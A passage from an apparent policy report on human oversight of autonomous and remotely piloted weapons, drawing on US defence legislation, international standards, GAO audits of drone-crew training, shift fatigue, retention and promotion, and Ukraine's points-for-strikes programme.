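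A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Faster testing affects operators because the demonstration before fielding is when officials outside the service look at training. If the Pentagon shortens the tests, there is less time for crews' misunderstandings to show up.

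An annual review could help operators if reviewers checked each time whether training had kept up with the software. It could also leave services unsure which version of the rules their training must meet. Trump's memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but does not specify who should carry it out.

### The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027

Congress has a chance to turn parts of the directive into law through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises most military spending (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The main argument for a statute is that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress, as Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, argued in Small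 Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and gives it more content. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or to end its operation;
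- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban lethal force by AI or autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

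The draft is stronger than the directive because an inspector could check most of the items on its list. The items would make it possible for an operator to intervene, but they are all properties of the weapon, and the draft sets no matching standard for the operator. A stop button meets the requirement for a means of termination even if the person beside it cannot recognise when to press it. The requirement for manual control assumes even more, since someone who takes over from a machine in the middle of an attack needs a skill that operators do not practise while supervising.

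The committee's draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (Office of Senator Coons, 2026), and one idea in that bill could lead to such a standard. The secretary of defense would sort weapons and AI systems by the level of human judgment needed to limit the risk to troops and civilians. The Pentagon could then attach a qualification to each category, with a higher one for an operator of a missile battery near an airport than for an operator of a system that hunts mines at sea. The bill would categorize only the systems, though, so the Pentagon would have to add the operator qualifications itself.

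The committee would also create a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For operators this may be the most useful part of the draft. In the earlier example of a system that misidentifies one target in 500, an operator on a short posting would probably never see a mistake. With the repository, instructors in every service could put real mistakes into their simulators. This would work only if instructors had access to it and crews reported near misses that might reflect badly on them.

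A strike in the war with Iran shows why it may be hard to decide what belongs in the repository. On the first day of the American operation, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whose argument Small Wars Journal recounts, traced the strike to Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and identifies targets, and to old information in its database. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. On Baker's account, the software worked as its makers intended, but people had failed to update the data. A repository limited to malfunctions would leave out such a case. An operator trained only in how the software behaves, and not in how old its information could be, might also miss the error.

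Under the testing provisions, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, as Arms Control Today notes.

The draft also provides for a command for robotic and autonomous systems, responsible for joint training and doctrine. Arms Control Today describes the command as a mandate, but the Senate Armed Services Committee describes its bill as permitting one, so it is unclear whether the command is required. Such a command could write a single qualification for operators in all the services, which no American office is currently required to do.

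These provisions were still a committee's proposal at the last public update on the bill. The House passed its own version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House draft included steps to improve the workforce's understanding of AI, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that it did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. In the Senate, the committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, who had added the language on "ultimate human responsibility", voted against the bill for other reasons.

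On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes it needed. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a procedural motion on 27 July. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise between the two versions. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the new Congress would have to start again.

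### Joint, NATO, British and UN standards

Rules for flying drones are more exact than rules for supervising weapons. In 2009 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued minimum training standards for drone operators in all the services. These set out four levels of basic qualification, with higher levels required for more demanding airspace and flight rules. NATO has its own agreement on training drone operators, STANAG 4670. Such standards exist because a badly flown drone can hit an airliner, and because allies who share airspace need to trust one another's crews.

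This is much closer to a testable standard than anything in Directive 3000.09, because an operator either holds a given level or does not. However, it mainly concerns the aircraft. A fully qualified drone operator may be excellent at keeping clear of other traffic but have no practice in judging whether a program has chosen the right target. As flying becomes automatic, a service that relied on such qualifications would be certifying a skill its operators use less and less.

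Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024 to put into practice the ethical principles it had adopted in 2022. One of these, "understanding", requires AI systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". The American directive has a similar principle, traceability, under which relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". Neither principle specifies how much an operator must understand or how to assess this. A commander could cite either one to argue for more training, but neither could settle a dispute over whether a particular crew had had enough.

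The provision from the UN talks on autonomous weapons is even shorter. The group of government experts agreed in its 2023 report that, when necessary, states should provide "appropriate training and instructions for human operators". The report lists this alongside limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation. States then gave the group until the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026 to draw up, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement.

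Negotiators who need consensus are unlikely to agree on training hours or pass marks, since a single state can block a figure that its own forces do not meet. A treaty could instead require each state to set its own written standard for each weapon and to retest operators against it after significant changes. Other states could then ask whether a state had met those requirements.

### The rules in practice

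The Army's goal was for each drone unit to fly at least 340 training hours a year. In fiscal 2015, according to GAO, 61 of 73 units flew fewer than half that. Half the goal is 170 hours, or a little over three hours a week for the whole unit. The obstacles included a lack of facilities, a lack of access to airspace, and an inability to fly more than one drone at a time. Individual operators could do little about them.

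These figures measure training and are not direct evidence about decisions to use weapons. GAO's recommendation concerned units that flew the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone. An Army review in 2015 found that drone units had more mishaps than units flying other aircraft, and officials told GAO that poor training had contributed. A mishap is usually damage to the drone, so this is some evidence that poor training affects handling. It is plausible that undertrained operators also judge a machine's targets worse, but that would need a separate test.

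Without the 340-hour figure, nobody could have shown that the units fell short. If the Army had only been required to provide "adequate" training, it could have argued that 150 hours was adequate in the circumstances. A testable standard therefore has some value even when units fail to meet it, because auditors and Congress can see the failure, although that doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. In 2020 the Army told GAO that it had changed its training strategy and given commanders new worksheets for planning flying hours around a unit's staffing, working equipment and available months. Planning around these limits is sensible, but a goal that adjusts to what a unit has available can gradually stop being a standard. GAO asked for an update in July 2024 and lists the recommendation as open, although the Army has since retired the Shadow.

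The Army defended its selection by citing a 98 per cent graduation rate. On its own, that rate could mean either that selection is excellent or that the course hardly ever fails anyone. If 10 students in a class of 100 lack the aptitude for the work and 98 graduate, at least 8 of the graduates lack it, however good the course is. The Army later added that it required entrance scores in line with those for its most technical aviation jobs, but this does not show whether people with higher scores operate drones better.

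The same difficulty would arise with the certificates that Directive 3000.09 requires, because a service under pressure to fill posts has a strong incentive to certify the people it has. Instructors in the Army's 15X course for new drone specialists also adjust the material for every class, so two graduates with the same qualification may have learned different systems.

The Air Force was short of instructors. GAO found in 2020 that the service had calculated how many its drone training unit needed from a 2009 syllabus of 49 training days, though the course had since grown to 83. If the need for instructors rises in proportion to the length of the course, the official number covered only about 59 per cent of the real need. The unit had been below even that number since fiscal 2016, and officials temporarily shortened the training to cope.

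The course had presumably been lengthened because crews needed to know more. When instructors ran short, it was shortened, though the demand for graduates did not fall. A service also needs its experienced operators as instructors, so shortages in the squadrons and the school make each other worse. Moving operators to the school takes crews from operations, while keeping them in the squadrons means the next class learns less.

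GAO closed this recommendation as implemented based on documents the Air Force provided in January 2025. Each year, the service now uses the planned number of students to recalculate how many instructors the school should have, and it adjusts that number when approved syllabus changes affect staffing. It first updated the number this way in December 2023. This is an improvement, and the same method would suit supervised weapons, where a software update could change the syllabus and therefore the number of instructors needed. The calculation does not ensure that the posts are filled.

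The Air Force also relies partly on staffing levels to judge whether pilots have time to train. Officials reason that the number of pilots authorised for each unit already allows for training, so a fully staffed unit should have the time. This is a fair assumption in quiet periods, but during a surge in operations a fully staffed unit can still spend all its hours on missions, and staffing levels would not show this.

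No published study compares crews who took the shortened Air Force course with crews who took the full one. The Air Force could make this comparison from its own records of simulator scores, later evaluations and the length of each crew's training. A certificate that records only that training was completed would not show which course a crew took.

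## Crew numbers, shifts and retention

A fully qualified crew can still be too tired or too inexperienced to notice that a weapon is about to make a mistake. Tiredness depends largely on how many crews share the hours, and experience depends on how long people stay. The fullest public records on both come from the US Air Force's drone force. They cover staffing, hours and how crews feel, but not how well crews judge targets.

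### From posts to hours in the seat

The Air Force counts its drone work in combat lines. One line keeps a drone over a region almost around the clock and includes the flights there and back. The crew ratio is the number of crews assigned to each line. A line needs a crew for all 168 hours of the week, so ten crews would fly 16.8 hours each, while six would have to fly 28.

The 28 hours include only time at the controls, so they can't be compared directly with the hours of an office job. Crews also attend briefings, write reports, train and do the squadron's paperwork. Some are always on leave, on a course or ill. If three of the ten crews are away, the other seven fly 24 hours each.

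Vacant posts add to each crew's workload. A Reaper needs a pilot and a sensor operator, so the scarcer group limits the number of crews. GAO found that in September 2019 the Air Force had filled 80 per cent of its authorised active-duty posts for attack-drone pilots and 72 per cent for sensor operators. If the vacancies were spread evenly across squadrons, a squadron entitled to ten crews for a line would have had 7.2, and each crew would have flown 23.3 hours a week, assuming no one took leave.

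Squadrons that are short of crews can lengthen their shifts. A line has 14 shifts a week to fill if they last twelve hours and 21 if they last eight. If each crew works five shifts a week, a line needs at least 2.8 crews on twelve-hour shifts and 4.2 on eight-hour shifts. Going back to eight hours takes 50% more crews, so a squadron that adopted twelve-hour shifts because it was short of crews cannot easily drop them until it gets more people or is assigned less flying.

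A thin roster also discourages people from admitting that they are tired. Air Force rules require a rest period before each duty day, and crew members whose rest is interrupted must tell their leaders and stay off flying until they have rested. Health officials at one drone base told GAO that crews often misreported how much rest they got. Squadron records would then show tired operators as rested. Members of one focus group also described misreporting, and said they did not want to harm the mission or leave the work to colleagues. Colleagues take on more of that work when the roster is thin. If one of six crews stands down for a week, the other five must each fly an extra 5.6 hours, but if one of ten does so, the other nine each fly less than two hours more.

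The same calculation applies to any weapon that needs continuous supervision. A missile battery on constant alert needs someone at its console 168 hours a week, even if nothing happens. Automation may reduce the number of people on each shift, but the shifts must still cover all of those hours.

### How losses set experience

If a constant share of operators leaves each year and the force does not grow, the average stay is about one divided by that share. For example, a force of 100 that replaces the ten operators it loses each year keeps them for ten years on average. As a larger share leaves each year, the proportion of operators with long experience falls faster than the average stay.

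| Share leaving each year | Average stay | Operators with five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 years | 59 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 4 years | 24 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 3.3 years | 17 per cent |

The difference matters for anyone whose main skill is spotting rare errors. Suppose again that a system misidentifies one target in 500, and that an operator handles 100 alerts a year. An operator who stays four years has about a 55 per cent chance of encountering at least one mistake, compared with about 86 per cent for one who stays ten years.

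The last row of the table is close to what the Air Force expected. Officials at Air Combat Command, one of the two active-duty commands that fly the Reaper, told GAO in its 2020 audit that they assumed they would have to replace about 30 per cent of drone pilots each year. Resignations alone are unlikely to explain so high a figure, because 18X pilots owe six years' service. It probably includes pilots who move to staff jobs, schools or other units, and who stay in the Air Force but no longer use their knowledge at the console.

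Real careers do not follow the formula exactly. A fixed service obligation keeps almost everyone for several years and then lets a whole intake leave at once. Growth also reduces the share of experienced operators. Between August 2015 and September 2019 the number of attack-drone pilots in post rose from 908 to 1,320. Even if no pilot had left, 31 per cent of those in post in 2019 would have arrived since 2015. A service that rapidly expands a new career field for operators of autonomous weapons will have the same problem, however well it retains its people.

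### Too few crews, 2014 to 2020

The Air Force flew 33 drone combat lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015. At ten crews a line, that increase alone requires 270 more crews. General Herbert Carlisle, then head of Air Combat Command, told senators in 2016 that the drone force was "a victim of its own success".

GAO's *Air Force* had described the shortage two years earlier. In 2008 the service had set an optimum crew ratio for some drone units without accounting for some of their tasks. Its officials thought the ratio too low, and units were operating below even that. The Air Force had no minimum ratio, although it had warned in its guidance that low ratios reduce combat capability and harm flight safety. In November 2015 it set a minimum of ten crews for each line, and in 2017 made this a formal manpower standard.

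A minimum number of crews per line is one of the few staffing rules that directly protect operators. When a commander asks for another drone, the service can reply that the extra line would take it below the minimum. The rule does not help if leaders waive it, and it does not ensure that crews are rested or experienced.

GAO's 2017 audit found that the Air Force still could not fill its drone pilot posts without borrowing pilots from crewed aircraft. GAO also recommended that the service revise its recovery plan to address pilots' workload. By then the Air Force had raised its top retention bonus for drone pilots from $25,000 to $35,000 a year, and Congress had authorised monthly flying pay of up to $1,000.

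About 55 per cent of drone pilots finishing their first service commitment took the retention bonus in fiscal 2016, and 60 to 64 per cent took it in each of the next three years. The Air Force aims for 60 to 65 per cent in settled career fields, but officials told GAO that the drone field needed more because its requirements had grown by about 74 per cent in five years. Acceptance rose from 55 to 75 per cent among pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft. Among 18X pilots, who are drone specialists, it rose from 47 to 63 per cent and then fell to 53. On this measure the specialists were less inclined to stay, but the measure is imperfect because some pilots stay without signing so that they can leave when they like.

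Sensor operators are enlisted, and the Air Force struggled to keep them partly because contractors were also recruiting them. An Air Force document justifying a bonus reported that companies were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year. In fiscal 2017 only 35 of the 84 sensor operators finishing their first enlistment signed on again (42 per cent). The rate rose to 64 per cent in the first part of fiscal 2019, after the Air Force introduced special pay and then bonuses. Senior sensor operators in GAO's focus groups nevertheless said the payments were too small to affect their decisions. The timing suggests that the money helped to keep junior operators, who have less to gain from a contractor's offer, but GAO did not test this.

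Pay could not give crews a break from combat. A Pentagon policy sets how long soldiers and airmen stay home after deploying abroad, but it did not cover drone crews because they fight from bases in the United States. Their units had been on a constant surge since 2007, fighting and training at the same time. Officials told GAO that crews could do only the training that fitted into combat missions. Leaders at one base said that people who wanted a rest from combat moved to the Air National Guard or left.

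In January 2017 the Air Force's chief of staff approved a combat-to-dwell policy. Combat-to-dwell is the ratio of a unit's time on combat operations to its time off them for training and rest. Under the policy, a squadron does only one or the other at any given time, so the Air Force needs more crews. If a line needs ten crews while its squadron is in combat, it needs 20 in all when squadrons spend equal time on and off, and 30 when they spend twice as long off as on. The Air Force planned to reach its goal in fiscal 2024, partly by creating a new wing.

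By 2020 the Air Force seemed unlikely to manage this. GAO found that it had met its recruiting target for drone pilots in only one of the five years to fiscal 2019, and its target for sensor operators in none of them. It had 45 per cent more attack-drone pilots than in August 2015, but the number of authorised posts had grown almost as fast, so the gap between pilots and posts had narrowed only from 22 to 20 per cent. For sensor operators the gap had widened from less than 10 per cent to 28 per cent. The training school was also short of instructors and could not quickly make up the difference.

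The Air Force had also recorded some improvements as finished before they reached crews. After a 2015 survey of the drone force, it drew up more than 140 initiatives, including one to rotate crews between day and night shifts only every four to six months. The Air Force marked that initiative complete, but the squadrons GAO visited were still rotating every five to eight weeks. Officials said "complete" meant the office running the programme had done its part and passed the matter on.

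### More pilots than posts

The shortage then turned into a surplus. The Air Force told GAO that it had filled more than 100 per cent of its drone-pilot posts since 2022, and 115 per cent in May 2024. GAO reports that officials attributed the improvement to "reduced requirements and high retention".

High retention keeps people with experience of the aircraft, but lower requirements can fill a career field without adding anyone to it. For example, a force with 1,000 pilots and 1,000 posts reaches 115 per cent staffing if the Air Force abolishes 130 posts. Crews then work shorter hours only if the flying falls along with the posts. The Air Force has not said how much each cause contributed. GAO's updates also give no matching figure for sensor operators, who were scarcer than pilots in 2019.

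The Air Force gave GAO no evidence about drone pilots' workload, one of the problems GAO had asked it to address. Instead, it showed that drone pilots accepted retention bonuses more often than pilots of crewed aircraft. The Air Force uses the acceptance rate as an indicator of quality of life. GAO accepted this evidence and closed the recommendation.

Bonus uptake is weak evidence about life in the squadron. A pilot may sign for $35,000 a year because the job is good or because the money makes up for a bad one. Pilots of crewed aircraft can also leave for the airlines, so their lower uptake may be due more to airline pay than to drone crews being happier. Uptake is even weaker evidence of how alert pilots are at the console, since an exhausted pilot who signs for several more years still improves the retention figures. Average weekly hours, the number of rest waivers and shift length would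 be better indicators, and squadrons need to record all three anyway to plan their flying.

In April 2024 Air Force Special Operations Command began a combat-to-dwell cycle that gives its drone units a year off combat for every six months on. Air Combat Command planned to start a cycle of six months on and six off in October 2025, but GAO's updates do not record whether it did. GAO also described the policy's progress inconsistently, reporting in one place that the Air Force had implemented it by June 2024 and in another that Air Combat Command's part was still a plan. Officials told GAO that crews needed the longer break to attend courses away from their bases, so crews with only six months off would still miss some of the training that prepares people for senior jobs.

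### The war with Iran

The surplus predates the war with Iran, which put heavy demands on the Reaper. The United States lost a quarter of its Reapers in the war, according to Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026). Aviation Week's *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers For MQ-9 Replacement* puts the losses at "dozens".

Losing a drone rarely means losing its crew, because most crews fly from the United States. Heavy losses can therefore leave the Air Force with more crews for each remaining aircraft. Whether those crews work less depends on how many lines commanders ask for. If 400 crews fly 40 lines, there are 10 crews per line and each crew flies 16.8 hours a week. If the Air Force has to cut its lines by a quarter because it lacks aircraft, the ratio rises to 13.3 and each crew flies 12.6 hours. If commanders instead demand a quarter more lines from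 the surviving aircraft, the ratio falls to eight and each crew flies 21 hours.

The Air Force does not appear to have published crew hours, staffing or retention for the war, so it is unclear which of these is closer to what happened. The 115 per cent figure from May 2024 is the latest public one, and it is for a peacetime force whose requirements had recently been cut. A 15 per cent surplus would have been little help in a long surge. If requirements rose by a quarter, the same pilots would fill 92 per cent of the posts.

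The Reaper's future will also affect whether crews stay. Congress is weighing a proposal to stop the Air Force retiring the aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*). The Air Force has also sped up work on a cheaper successor, with an airframe costing about $10 million before sensors and other systems (Novelly, 2026, *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran*). Pilots near the end of a service commitment therefore have to decide whether to stay when the Reaper may be gone in a few years and its successor does not exist yet.

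A cheaper aircraft makes the crew problem bigger. If the Air Force bought all 500 it wants and kept only 100 of them constantly in the air, with ten crews for each of those 100, it would need 1,000 pilots and 1,000 sensor operators. Combat-to-dwell would at least double both numbers. In December 2019 the Air Force had 1,768 drone pilots of all kinds. It is unlikely to find enough people, so it will be under strong pressure to have each crew handle several aircraft and leave more of the work to software.

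### Twelve hours at the console

In 2016 the leaders of Air Force Special Operations Command asked military researchers to study one of its Reaper squadrons, which was short of crews. Their study gives the closest look at what short staffing does during a shift. The squadron had moved from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts to keep up with its missions. Crews worked five days and had two off, for 60 hours a week or more, and changed rapidly between day and night shifts. Leaders regularly waived the rest rules.

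*U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) reports on a three-day visit to a unit of 145 pilots and sensor operators, 72 of whom took part. They filled in questionnaires before and after missions and gave interviews during breaks. More than half arrived for work at least moderately fatigued, and about 40 per cent had slept six hours or less. After the shift, 62 per cent of pilots and 38 per cent of sensor operators described themselves as very or extremely fatigued.

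The researchers also asked participants to rate their own performance at different times in the shift, on a scale from −3 (their worst) through 0 (their average) to 3 (their best).

| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 0.66 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −1.06 |
| Evening shift | 1.29 | 1.63 | 0.20 | −0.66 | −1.49 |

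Crews on both shifts thought they were at their best about three hours in and got steadily worse after that. In interviews they described a sharp drop after about six hours and said the fourth long shift in a row was the hardest. About 62 per cent of respondents said fatigue affected how well they did their job. Most of the rest said they were tired too but had found ways to cope, such as caffeine.

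Scheiman and colleagues recommended returning to eight-hour shifts, enforcing rest, limiting waivers to urgent cases and adding people. The ratings support shorter shifts, though eight hours may still be too long at night. If performance fell at a constant rate between measurements, crews on the evening shift dropped below their own average after about six hours and 40 minutes, so they would still be below it at the end of an eight-hour shift. Crews who had slept properly might last longer, since these crews were already tired when they started.

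The researchers also suggested treating each run of shifts as a short deployment. Crews would sleep in reserved rooms on base, drop their squadron paperwork and answer to an officer whose main job was to see that they rested. This would protect sleep without needing many more pilots. But crews would lose their evenings at home, and the researchers acknowledged that some might see confinement to base as a punishment.

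The finding most relevant to autonomous weapons is that crews reported growing tired during lulls, especially on surveillance missions when they mainly watched people or places. Excitement reduced their fatigue during strikes and other critical moments. A drone crew that has followed a target for an hour has had time to become alert. But the supervisor of an autonomous weapon may spend nearly the whole shift in a lull, and would then be least alert just before a warning that allows only seconds to respond.

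Self-rated performance does not measure control quality. A rating of −1.49 means that people thought they were doing worse than their own average. It does not show how much worse, or whether they approved more wrong targets, refused more right ones or took longer to intervene. Slower intervention is the most likely effect, because the cognitive symptoms that crews reported were mainly slower reactions and weaker concentration. But a tired operator could also become more cautious and refuse good recommendations, or less cautious and accept bad ones, and the ratings do not show which.

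People may also be poor judges of their own work. Crews who disliked the twelve-hour shifts had a reason to say their performance fell, and those proud of coping had a reason to deny it. Half the unit did not take part, and there was no comparison group on shorter shifts. The researchers did not test reactions or record errors. The published figures may also contain a mistake. The most common rating at the end of the evening shift appears as 3, the top of the scale, although the average was −1.49. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign.

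Measuring control quality would take a simulator and one more hour from each participant. Crews could judge the same mixture of right and wrong machine recommendations early in one shift and late in another. Half of them would do the late session first, so that practice did not distort the result. If operators scored the same in both sessions, twelve-hour shifts would still be bad for crews, but the argument that they reduce the quality of human control would be much weaker.

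### Hours and schedules, or combat

Air Force surveys have pointed to working hours and schedules as what wears drone crews down, though many people assume it is killing by remote control. *Facets of Occupational Burnout Among U.S. Air Force Active Duty* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) reports a survey of 426 pilots and sensor operators, 296 on active duty and 130 in the National Guard and Reserve. Respondents named long hours, shift work, awkward equipment and the strain of combining war with home life among their main sources of stress, but did not rank combat among the top ones. Just over half of each group attributed a moderate to large part of their stress to shift work.

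Ouma and colleagues used a questionnaire that defines burnout as emotional exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a low sense of being effective at it. Among active-duty operators, 26 per cent had high exhaustion and 16 per cent had high cynicism, compared with 14 and 7 per cent of those in the Guard and Reserve. Few in either group doubted that they were effective.

Operators in both groups flew the same aircraft, so the comparison suggests that the work need not be exhausting. Working hours are an obvious explanation for the difference. About 57 per cent of active-duty operators reported working 51 hours a week or more, against 20 per cent of the others. The active-duty figure is doubtful, because the published answers about hours add up to 319 from only 296 people. But even if all the surplus answers were in the top band, removing them would leave the share at nearly half.

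Other findings also weaken the case that hours caused the difference in exhaustion. About half of the Guard and Reserve operators were over 40, a far larger share than on active duty, and older people may cope better or may have settled lives near their base. Active-duty operators also complained more about remote locations, unclear careers and postings they had not chosen. The difference in average exhaustion between the groups was modest, at 0.42 of a standard deviation, which is below the 0.50 that Ouma and colleagues had set as the threshold for a difference important to operations. The difference looks larger when the groups are compared by the percentage of operators with high scores.

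The surveys continued as the drone force grew. *Reassessment of Occupational Health Among U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues, 2017) reports on a later survey, answered by 1,161 operators, about 40 per cent of those invited. The survey asked about sleep, exercise, alcohol and medical care. The paper's summary of earlier research also attributes stress more to long hours, rotating shifts and too few people than to images of war.

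The agreement among the three Air Force studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the psychologist Wayne Chappelle worked on all of them. GAO's auditors reached similar findings independently. In 2019 they held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. Participants in 12 groups said it was hard to get enough sleep, and participants in 13 said shift work had harmed their family or social life. A specialist team at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada told the auditors that people adjust better if they stay on one shift for three or four months. Crews there changed shifts after weeks, and on days off those on the midnight shift had to choose between keeping to their sleeping pattern and seeing their families. One participant said, "I destroy my circadian rhythm to spend time with my kids."

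Participants in 13 of the 14 focus groups said that witnessing or causing violence had a negative psychological effect, so a ranking of stressors is not enough reason to dismiss combat. A survey of average stress will tend to rank long hours first because they affect everyone every week, while a strike that goes wrong affects a few people badly. Ouma and colleagues cautioned that individual operators might find combat highly stressful even though the group did not rank it near the top.

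The ranking still has a practical use for operators. The Air Force cannot take the violence out of a strike mission, but it can decide how many crews share a line and how often they change shifts. It can also check how its crews are coping, though 66 of the 105 focus-group participants said that it had never assessed their stress and fatigue in the job.

None of the surveys linked fatigue or burnout to a decision about a weapon. Ouma and colleagues did not measure whether exhausted operators performed worse, and noted that many of those with high scores might be resilient and remain fit to fly.

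## Promotion, recognition and strike rewards

A well-rested crew may still approve a bad attack if its superiors reward only attacks. Promotions and medals influence which operators stay in the job and how high they rise. Operators also learn from rewards what their superiors care about, and so what to aim for during a shift. A service might keep experienced drone pilots by promoting them as readily as fighter pilots, but still encourage bad attacks by favouring those with the most strikes.

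### Promotion

The US Air Force used to promote drone pilots less often than pilots of crewed aircraft. In a 2014 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 24 promotion boards, the panels of senior officers who choose whom to promote. It found that drone pilots had a lower promotion rate than the average for other pilots in 20 of them. In seven of the eight boards for lieutenant colonel held from 2006 to 2012, drone pilots had a lower rate than every other group.

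GAO reported in 2019 that most of the gap had closed. In eight of the ten promotion boards for major and lieutenant colonel held from 2013 to 2017, drone pilots' promotion rate was within ten percentage points of other pilots'. The exception was promotion to colonel.

| Pilots of | Promoted to lieutenant colonel, 2017 | Promoted to colonel, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 15 of 20 (75 per cent) | 1 of 5 (20 per cent) |
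| Bombers | 18 of 23 (78 per cent) | 13 of 21 (62 per cent) |
| Fighters | 75 of 90 (83 per cent) | 32 of 51 (63 per cent) |
| Transport and tanker aircraft | 143 of 199 (72 per cent) | 34 of 65 (52 per cent) |

GAO warned that the number of drone pilots was small. Even if their chance of becoming colonel in 2016 had matched the other pilots' rate of about 58 per cent, a result as poor as one promotion among five candidates would occur about one time in ten. But their promotion rate differed notably from that of the other pilots throughout the five years, so chance alone is a less likely explanation.

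Air Force officials credit the improvement at the lower ranks to the 18X career field, which they said had produced more skilled and competitive candidates. They had blamed the earlier gap on commanders who met the demand for drone crews by transferring their less competitive pilots. Air Force documents support this explanation, showing that pilots sent to drones had tended to score lower on flight-safety evaluations.

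The officials' account of the improvement fits the dates less well. Officers usually come up for promotion to lieutenant colonel after about 15 years, so a new lieutenant who joined the 18X field in 2010 would not have done so until the mid-2020s. But promotion rates to lieutenant colonel were already better from 2013, when most of the majors being considered must have begun in crewed aircraft. The improvement more likely came about because the Air Force relied less on pilots whom other squadrons were willing to lose, and let some pilots who had converted from crewed aircraft stay permanently. Permanent drone pilots rose from 58 per cent of the total in December 2013 to 83 per cent in September 2018. Promotion boards may also have grown used to drone pilots' records, or weaker candidates may have left before they were due for consideration.

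GAO did not separate these explanations. In 2014 it had recommended that the Air Force analyse whether flying drones in itself affected promotion. By February 2019 the Air Force had fully carried out the audit's six other recommendations, but not this one.

How soon a service creating a career field for operators of autonomous weapons can expect a similar improvement depends on the cause. If the improvement came from recruiting specialists, it will reach the senior ranks as slowly as the first 18X officers did. If it came from ending bad transfers, the service can get much of the benefit at once by refusing to staff its consoles with people other units do not want.

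Drone pilots also had fewer of the headquarters and training posts that prepare officers for high rank. In fiscal 2018 the Air Force had 83 such posts for drone pilots and 330 for fighter pilots, or one for every 29 drone pilots and one for every 12 fighter pilots it required. Officials attributed the gap to the field being new. The shortage of posts left fewer people with drone experience in the offices that write requirements and rules for future weapons.

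Promotion boards look at performance, leadership, education and breadth of experience, and GAO's account of the process includes no measure of how well a pilot judges targets. Equal promotion rates make it more likely that an operator with doubts has a sympathetic superior, but they do not show that the Air Force promotes the operators with the best judgement.

### Medals

In February 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta created the Distinguished Warfare Medal for extraordinary achievements that directly affected combat, including those of drone pilots and cyber operators far from the fighting. It ranked above the Bronze Star. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected that someone in no physical danger could receive a higher honour than a soldier under fire. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, ordered a review and withdrew the medal in April, before anyone had received it.

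Hagel proposed adding a mark to existing medals instead. In January 2016 the Pentagon introduced the "R" device, a small letter standing for "remote". Recipients wear it on the ribbon of a medal earned for an immediate effect on combat from outside the danger area. This settled the dispute over how the medals ranked, because a drone pilot's award was no longer ranked against one for bravery.

The dispute was over whether danger or effect should count for more, and neither criterion helps an operator who holds fire. A crew that destroys a mortar about to shell friendly troops has an obvious effect on combat, while a crew that notices in time that the "mortar" is a drainpipe prevents a mistaken strike without visibly changing the operation. A generous commander could write a citation for the second crew, but one for the first is much easier to write. There is no good evidence that either award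 affected how long operators stayed or how they chose targets.

### Ukraine's points for strikes

Ukraine rewards strikes far more directly. Its Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called e-Points, began as a trial in August 2024. A crew that hits a target uploads the evidence to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield-management system. A claim normally needs two recordings, one from the attacking drone as it closes in and one from a second drone that shows the result (Shevko, 2025, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*). Analysts in Kyiv check the time stamps, decide whether the crew damaged or destroyed the target, and award the points. The unit spends them on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Market, and the state pays the manufacturer.

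Points go to units, so operators get better equipment from them but no personal income. Some operators also receive money. In ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026), a drone battalion commander said that operators regularly get payments for destroyed equipment, depending on their unit's command.

Barker (2025), in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, listed the values in force that autumn:

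| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Infantry soldier wounded / killed | 8 / 12 |
| Drone pilot wounded / killed | 15 / 25 |
| Tank damaged / destroyed | 20 / 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |

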